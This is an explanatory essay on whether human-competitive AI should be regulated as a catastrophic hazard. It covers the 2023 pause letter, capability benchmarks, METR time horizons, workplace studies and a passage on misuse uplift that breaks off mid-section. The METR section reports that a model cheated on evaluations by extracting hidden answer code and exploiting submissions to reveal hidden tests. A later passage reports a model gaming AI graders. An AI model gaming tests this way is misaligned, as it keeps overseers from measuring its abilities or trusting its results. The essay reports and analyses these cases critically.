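# Should human-competitive AI be regulated as a catastrophic hazard?

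## What the claim of human-competitive AI is and where the dispute began

Human-competitive AI is artificial intelligence that does a task as well as people who do it, and cheaply or quickly enough to compete with them. The dispute is over what governments should do if such systems become good at many kinds of work at once. One proposal is to regulate them like nuclear reactors or dangerous pathogens, with controls in place before anything goes wrong, because a single failure could hurt a very large number of people. Specialists had discussed the idea for years before an open letter brought it to the general public in March 2023.

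### The letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The letter's central claim is that contemporary AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". FLI followed this claim with four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and outsmart them? Should they risk losing control of their civilization? FLI wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions.

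The claim supports some of these worries better than others. A machine that writes about as well as a copywriter is good enough to produce a flood of propaganda and put some copywriters out of work, but not obviously good enough to take over a civilization. FLI's letter did not argue that such a machine could lead to a takeover, but cited twelve works in a footnote, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. These two works address quite different dangers. Critics soon replied that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

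FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

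That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very high for an engineered product. FLI cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent, but those principles require only that systems pose no *unreasonable* safety risk. Cars can meet that requirement, though it is hard to see how any car could meet FLI's.

Alongside the pause came a list of seven policies, which has aged better than the pause itself:

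- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

### Who signed, and why

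FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused charities. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. FLI's list of prominent signatories also includes the chief executive of Stability AI and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, on whom a pause depended.

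Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March. FLI counted 27,565 by 5 May, and its *FLI Open Letters* page later showed 31,810. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before FLI was ready to verify signatures.

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to find out what the signatories believed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. From 143 emails they got 37 contributions, by interview or written form, and they spoke to 21 signatories in person. It was a course paper without peer review, the sample is small and tilted towards one university, and it excludes people who refused to sign by design. The answers are still useful because the respondents were mostly experts whom FLI had approached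 personally.

Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Their motives were more tactical: to give companies a justification for being cautious, to prompt regulators to act, and to make the public pay attention. Asked what worried them, they talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, who had done doctoral research on programming tools at MIT, argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

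So a count of signatures is poor evidence that experts expected a catastrophe. The signatories agreed much more about regulation, and none thought that AI could be left wholly to the free market. People can apparently favour strict rules without sharing the letter's worst fears. Vardi, who told the students that "doomsday is not upon us", was one of three people who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

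The signatories were right about the pause. Anthony Aguirre (2024), executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), wrote in *The Pause Letter*, a year to the day after the open letter was published, that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. Bengio had never thought six months would be enough but wanted to start somewhere, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. FLI has since made a larger demand, a moratorium on superintelligence.

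### Two meanings of "human-competitive"

FLI cited two reports on GPT-4 for the line about general tasks. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, describes early experiments with the model, and the other is OpenAI's own technical report. Two reports on a single model, one of them by its developer, are thin support for a statement about "contemporary AI systems", although FLI said only that these systems were "becoming" human-competitive.

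A third paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, often comes up in this connection, though FLI cited it in the footnote on risks. In it, Rock, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These figures measure "exposure", meaning the technical capacity to make a person's work more efficient, and do not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. They are based on judgments by human raters and GPT-4 about which tasks qualified, not on observing a model do the jobs. They also depend heavily on assumptions about other software. In the paper's later version, the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected is 1.8% for models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% when current and likely future software built around them is included.

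The phrase "human-competitive" is older than the letter and used to have a much narrower meaning. It comes from genetic programming, in which software generates a population of programs, scores each one on a problem, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, called a result human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria. For example, a result qualified if it matched or improved on a patented invention, was publishable as new science regardless of who or what produced it, solved a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field, or performed competitively in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

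AI researchers often tested their methods on toy problems that nobody else cared about. *Definition of "Human-Competitive"*, a 2003 web page, presents the eight criteria as a remedy, under which a result is judged on its merits and gets no credit for having come from a machine. That is sensible, but the criteria are also generous. One of the 76 results Koza listed was a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. The discipline gives annual prizes on the same criteria, and Langdon (2018), in *Human-Competitive Awards 2018*, describes that year's winner, a monitor that people with Parkinson's disease wear at home. Its only function is to measure their involuntary movements so that doctors can adjust the dose of a drug, and several hospitals were using it.

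The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define "human-competitive" in its letter, but in its FAQ it described current systems as human-competitive at "a very wide variety of tasks". It distinguished this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would compete with the best humans at almost any task. The claim therefore requires more than a single good result but less than AGI. FLI did not specify how many tasks count as a wide variety, whether the people in the comparison are experts or beginners, or how often the machine has to succeed.

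Success on one task cannot settle the broader claim, and many successes may not settle it either. Koza's 76 results, which range from antennas to quantum computing, show that researchers can apply the method widely, but the researchers set up each problem afresh, and each resulting program does one job. Koza's criteria also don't measure reliability. They apply to the best output and ignore failed attempts, so a system that produced one patentable circuit in a thousand tries would meet them, even though it would be too unreliable for an employer who needed a circuit by a deadline.

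Language models are a harder case, because the same trained model can draft a contract and debug a program. Success at one of these tasks is some evidence about the other, but how much has to be measured, and different tests can give very different results. In late 2025 the AI Safety Newsletter reported that AI agents scored highly on narrow benchmarks, while the best of them could fully automate only 2.5% of a set of real freelance-style projects in fields such as architecture and video game development. That figure is old for this field, and it was already rising. Establishing FLI's claim requires a defined range of tasks, a fair sample from it, people who do the same work, and success rates for both the AI and the people.

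### Training, compute and the frontier

The letter's demand also had a hole in it: nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". To fill it one needs some vocabulary.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Later stages reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Engineers do not program the resulting abilities by hand. They discover many of them by testing the finished model, so a regulator cannot tell from the design what a model will be able to do.

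Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The Future of Life Institute proposed it as the measure of a model's power, so that a pause would cover training runs above some threshold. Its policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) reproduced an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had not published the true figure. Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it fairly easily and because few companies supply the chips. But it measures a model's ability only indirectly. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from less compute, so models trained below a fixed threshold can gradually become more capable.

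General-purpose AI is a model that can do many kinds of task, including some its developers did not specifically train it for, and that other firms can build into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines frontier systems as those at the edge of both capabilities and risks. Several laws define them by a compute threshold instead.

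People on both sides of the dispute use "hazard", "risk" and "catastrophe" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of chlorine next to a town. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For the tank, it depends on the valves, the inspections and how many people live downwind. A catastrophe is harm that has happened on a very large scale. The tank is a hazard even if the risk is tiny and it never causes a catastrophe.

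In the simplest arithmetic, risk is probability multiplied by harm. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 50,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths a year, the same as a stretch of road that reliably kills five. The law still has good reason to treat them differently, because engineers can learn from each accident on the road but will probably have no accident at the plant to learn from before the catastrophic one. Regulating AI as a catastrophic hazard means treating it like the plant, by controlling the source of the danger in advance based on the worst it could do, as well as punishing particular harmful uses afterwards.

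### Four claims that can fail separately

FLI's case for doing this comes down to four claims:

1. AI systems match people across many tasks.
2. Systems with that capacity can cause harm on a very large scale.
3. Developers will not prevent the harm unaided.
4. Law can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all of them. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are, should give the whole about 41%. (That is not in itself a reason to do nothing. People insure their houses against fires they think unlikely.)

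AI could match people across many tasks without being a catastrophic hazard. Machines could equal accountants, translators and paralegals and still produce only the ordinary harms of bad accounts, bad translations and bad legal advice, for which courts have remedies. Harm on a very large scale, meanwhile, may not require broad ability. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentioned in its FAQ that researchers showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could instead generate novel biochemical weapons. That model was a specialised tool, far from human-competitive at general tasks. The example seems to weaken the framing of FLI's own letter, because if the danger lies in particular abilities, a law based on general competence will miss some dangerous systems and burden some harmless ones.

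The claim about developers concerns their incentives. FLI believed that the leading labs would have liked a pause but that competition stopped them from taking one. There was no pause in the following year, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, since a company might think a six-month pause pointless and still test its models carefully. Aguirre drew the stronger conclusion that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

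Someone could accept the rest of the Future of Life Institute's argument and still doubt that law can do the job. In its policy brief, the Institute pointed to the ban on biological weapons, the pause on human genetic engineering and the approval of new drugs, and wrote that humankind was much safer as a result. It did not estimate what those controls had cost. *AI Regulation*, a law-review essay, sets out the practical obstacles for AI: which part of government would enforce the rules, how to keep their scope from growing too broad, and what standard an inspector would apply when technical experts have not agreed on one. Aguirre preferred the comparison with aviation, where a federal regulator made flying both safe and popular. But aviation regulators have had many crashes to investigate, most of them far short of a catastrophe, and it is not clear that AI regulators will have the same chance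 to learn.

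## How AI systems are compared with people

Researchers compare AI systems with people in four main ways: setting a fixed test with an answer key, measuring the length of the tasks a system can complete, having professionals blindly compare its work with another professional's, and giving it jobs that people have already been paid to do. The results range from nearly perfect to nearly zero, sometimes for models released within weeks of each other. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, the choice of people and the pass mark.

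### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and every model is given the same questions, so they are useful for ranking models. They are less useful for comparing models with people, because scores also depend on factors that have little to do with ability.

ARC-AGI-3, a recent example, is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it, so AI systems are compared only with ordinary people who succeeded at that level.

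In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none" (96.7%) than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

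Both scores are valid, but the Standard harness score is the one to use for ranking because every company's model gets the same interface. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since a person playing a game remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. It is certainly more useful to a regulator who wants to know what the product can do.

It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in the Standard harness. The Next Web admits to having published this comparison. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness was lowering Sol's score. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the foundation's own results with Astra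 support the claim.

Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at the foundation's rate of roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra therefore beat people at these games, but it was not human-competitive if the term includes price. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which most real-world situations lack.

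SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which automated tests then check. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A flawless programmer could therefore have been marked wrong on about 16% of the benchmark.

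OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so it is hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed".

### Time horizons

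Even a sound benchmark score is hard to interpret. A model that scores 70% on a coding test could be nearly as good as a programmer or far worse. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more intuitive unit called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

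METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires people with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. A model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

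A horizon of two hours describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

With task length *t*, 50% horizon *h* and slope *b*, the chance of success *p* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The slope, *b*, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and two points on the curve determine it. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. METR put its 80% horizon on the same tasks at 27 minutes. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (289/27)^*b* must equal 4. That gives *b* = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58.

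This is a shallow slope. Each time the task gets half as long, the odds of success rise by a factor of only 2^0.58, or about 1.5. The two published figures imply the following curve for Opus 4.5:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 22% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
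| 7 seconds | 99% |

An employer who read that the model had a horizon of nearly five hours might give it an afternoon's work, and would get a usable result about half the time. A job with five consecutive stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only 33% of the time unless someone checked the work between stages.

The bottom of the table is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could skew the result. The seven-second figure probably means that the curve fits badly at the extremes.

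There is also reason to be more optimistic than the table suggests, because a model with a 50% success rate overall can still be consistent on many individual tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model always completes can get much more reliable work than the average implies.

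The choice of success rate can also change how much progress AI systems appear to have made. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Three months later, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

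That pair of models is unusual, since METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over the long run. The 80% figure has also changed a lot since then. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of METR's chart by the writer Ramez Naam, puts it at four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR's individual estimates are very noisy. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which changed its estimates for the same models. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from roughly 110% to roughly 50%.

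This problem gets worse as models improve, because fitting the curve requires some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, but she still thought the result made her January forecast look too low. She had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Noise makes a single estimate less reliable, but it is not a good reason to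 assume that the true value is lower.

With GPT-5.6 Sol the method broke down. Reviewing its results in June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon then depended on what to do with the runs in which it cheated:

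- counted as failures, METR's usual rule, they gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40
- left out, they gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400
- counted as successes, they gave more than 270 hours

The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Dropping the cheating runs left it without data on several of the most informative long tasks, and its tasks can measure only up to about 16 hours, far below 270. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

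There may be no single right way to count runs in which a system steals the answer. A customer who wanted working software would count them as failures. But someone assessing the system as a hazard should care that it can find and exploit weaknesses nobody told it about, and counting those runs as failures makes the more worrying model look weaker.

METR has since built a harder test suite, which includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that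 this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, so the week should be treated as approximate. The reported doubling time fits the earlier trend of about four months.

Better tasks would not remove the other objection, which concerns the people the models are compared with. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and METR says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Naam estimates that an expert who already knows the particular field could be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes METR's contractors a week could take such an expert half a day.

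### Blind grading of professional work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a computer can check the results. Most office work is neither software nor checkable by computer, so OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, uses human judges to cover more of it.

OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. It asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. The 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI made 220 public, took a professional about seven hours on average. A professional and a model each do the task, and other professionals in the same occupation compare the two results without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the graders think the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

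In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at just under 48%. It is mildly reassuring that a competitor's model came first on a test OpenAI designed. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. These scores are striking because the models were compared with experienced people doing their own jobs.

However, a 50% score does not mean that a model can do half of a job, or even half of these tasks. Graders choose which of two documents they prefer, and both may be bad. The score also doesn't reflect how much worse the losing document is. If a model's accounts were slightly neater than a colleague's nine times in ten, but included an invented bank balance the tenth time, it would score 90%, and no firm could use it unsupervised. The tasks also come with instructions and files, so somebody has already worked out what needs doing and found the material,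 which in many jobs is the hard part.

OpenAI now has an internal successor test with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. This result doesn't show how either model compares with a consultant, and outsiders cannot check the test because OpenAI keeps it private.

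Some other results OpenAI gave for the same model are more informative because they count errors as an employer would. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a model has to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's Medicaid spending on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and a user who asked only once would not know which kind of question they had. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is even stricter about single mistakes. On its main measure, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI reports that Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but Astra's pass rate may still be low.

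Many newer tests also replace human graders with AI to save money, which gives models something new to exploit. In an early review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative feedback from users, but an AI-graded score could easily miss such a failure.

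### Completing real paid projects

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a more commercial test. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as game development, product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630, although half took under 12 hours. The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

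A client would not accept most of the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Many submissions were incomplete, some were corrupt or unusable files, and others were of poor quality, such as a video much shorter than the brief required or a building whose appearance changed between pictures. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data work.

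Models of the same generation score nearly 48% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, largely because the two benchmarks sample different work. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well, while the Remote Labor Index is full of three-dimensional models, video and design files, which these systems could barely open. The average Remote Labor Index project also took about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and an error anywhere can make the whole project fail. The pass marks differ too, because a GDPval grader choosing between two documents has to prefer one or call a tie, while a client can reject the only one offered.

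Roughly, a model of late 2025 could often match a professional on a well-specified document but could almost never deliver a complete multimedia project, so it would be wrong to average the two scores or treat only one as true. METR's time horizons have grown several times over since then, which makes the 2.5% score badly out of date as a measure of current AI.

None of these scores includes price, though a worker who costs ten times as much as an equally good one is hardly competitive. METR's "expenditure horizon" is meant to measure performance and price together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

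METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, based on interviews with two contributors and an estimate by an AI model. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly tuned record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful gains, of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were good value for easy improvements, but spending more on them produced few hard ones. This suggests that AI labour is not automatically cheap, although the human figure is very uncertain and newer models might do better.

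### What happens at work

Tests of every kind leave out most of what happens in a workplace. In a real job, someone has to choose the task, fit it in with other people's work and decide whether the result was any good. Studies of people using AI cover these things, but researchers have much less control over the conditions.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would have taken about twice as much coding as before.

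This may be because writing code was never the main bottleneck, and people still have to review it, test it and decide what is worth building. Or much of the extra code may be bad, or developers may be using it for tidying, testing and private tools, which have some value but do not show up as releases. In any of these cases, even if a model writes code much faster than a person, it does not speed up a software project by the same factor.

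Research is an even harder test because there is no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents carried out the projects competently without producing research that specialists accepted.

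METR's November tests had similar results. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

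A plausible explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can with code and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, the gap in judgment could last longer than the gaps in coding did. But it need not be permanent, and developers have a strong incentive to close it.

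Figures from inside the AI companies also look less impressive than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based projections of task length are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times too long for Google's, and concludes that the charts are wrong about the real world.

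At the 50% success level, the conflict is smaller than it looks. If a task rated at a week on METR's scale takes an insider half a day, then a model that completes week-long benchmark tasks half the time should complete four-hour tasks for OpenAI's researchers about half the time, which is close to what OpenAI reports. This calculation favors METR because it uses the largest correction anyone has proposed. At 80% success, even a correction that large doesn't resolve the conflict, and Naam's argument is stronger. Real work seems to contain many more small ways to fail than benchmark tasks do, and these matter most to people who need reliable results.

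### What "human-competitive at general tasks" now means

When the Future of Life Institute's letter said in March 2023 that AI systems were "becoming" human-competitive, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that took a person about four minutes. If the claim is read as saying that AI could already compete with skilled workers, it was a large exaggeration, but the cautious word "becoming" has held up well.

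At the end of 2026, strong evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. The best models can do a wide range of digital tasks about as well as a qualified person who is new to the project, if the task is self-contained, the instructions are clear and someone can check the result. These include tasks in software, mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and much routine professional writing and analysis. The software tasks can apparently be as long as a working week. Unlike any of Koza's genetic programs, a single model can do all of this.

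The claim still fails if "general" means most of what people do for a living. No test described here involves physical work, and few involve dealing with colleagues or customers over weeks. The agents also lacked judgment, as specialists rejected their research and METR's staff could not use the agents' designs. Models are less reliable than people too, since a model may succeed only half the time at a five-hour task that a person would usually finish, or at least say they were stuck on.

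These failures are good reasons to doubt that AI is about to replace the average accountant, but much weaker reasons to think it harmless. A system that is far too unreliable to employ can still be reliable enough to misuse, because a criminal can often try again after a failure, whereas an accountant has to be right every time. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Retrying does not help with tasks that the model always fails, which made up about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

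## Deliberate misuse of capable systems

The simplest way for a capable AI system to cause large-scale harm is for somebody to use it for that purpose, which can happen without any malfunction. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), criminal misuse has already caused harm, but the conditions that could produce a catastrophe are still unclear. The case for treating AI as a catastrophic hazard depends on rare and very large attacks, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments and simulations that cover parts of an attack.

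### A chain of steps

To carry out a large attack, an attacker has to acquire the knowledge, then get materials or access, then make something work, and finally use it before anyone intervenes. Most attempts fail because a failure at any one step is usually enough to end them. AI increases the danger if it gets people past steps that would otherwise have stopped them.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and an attacker with a search engine and some textbooks has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance of finishing is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance to 70% at every step, the chance of finishing rises to about 17%, more than five times as high. If AI helps that much with just one step, the chance of finishing rises only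 to about 4%.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3% |
| 70% at one, 50% at four | 4% |
| 70% at all five | 17% |
| 95% at four, 1% at the fifth | 0.8% |
| 100% at four, 1% at the fifth | 1% |
| 95% at four, 10% at the fifth | 8% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can reasonably disagree about the same test results. Someone who thinks AI helps a bit with every step should be alarmed, while someone who thinks it explains things well but cannot obtain materials or do the physical work should be doubtful, because the remaining steps will still stop nearly everyone. The bottom three rows describe a project with one very hard step. Modest help with that step raises the chance of success tenfold, while perfect help with the other four adds almost nothing.

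In practice the steps are not independent, because a person skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the others. The expected number of successes also depends on how many people try. If a hundred people try, a 3% chance means about three successes and a 17% chance means about seventeen. A system that makes the project look feasible may also lead more people to try.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

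*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The staff who scored the work did not know who had used AI.

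Only four of the AI users (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though the difference was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

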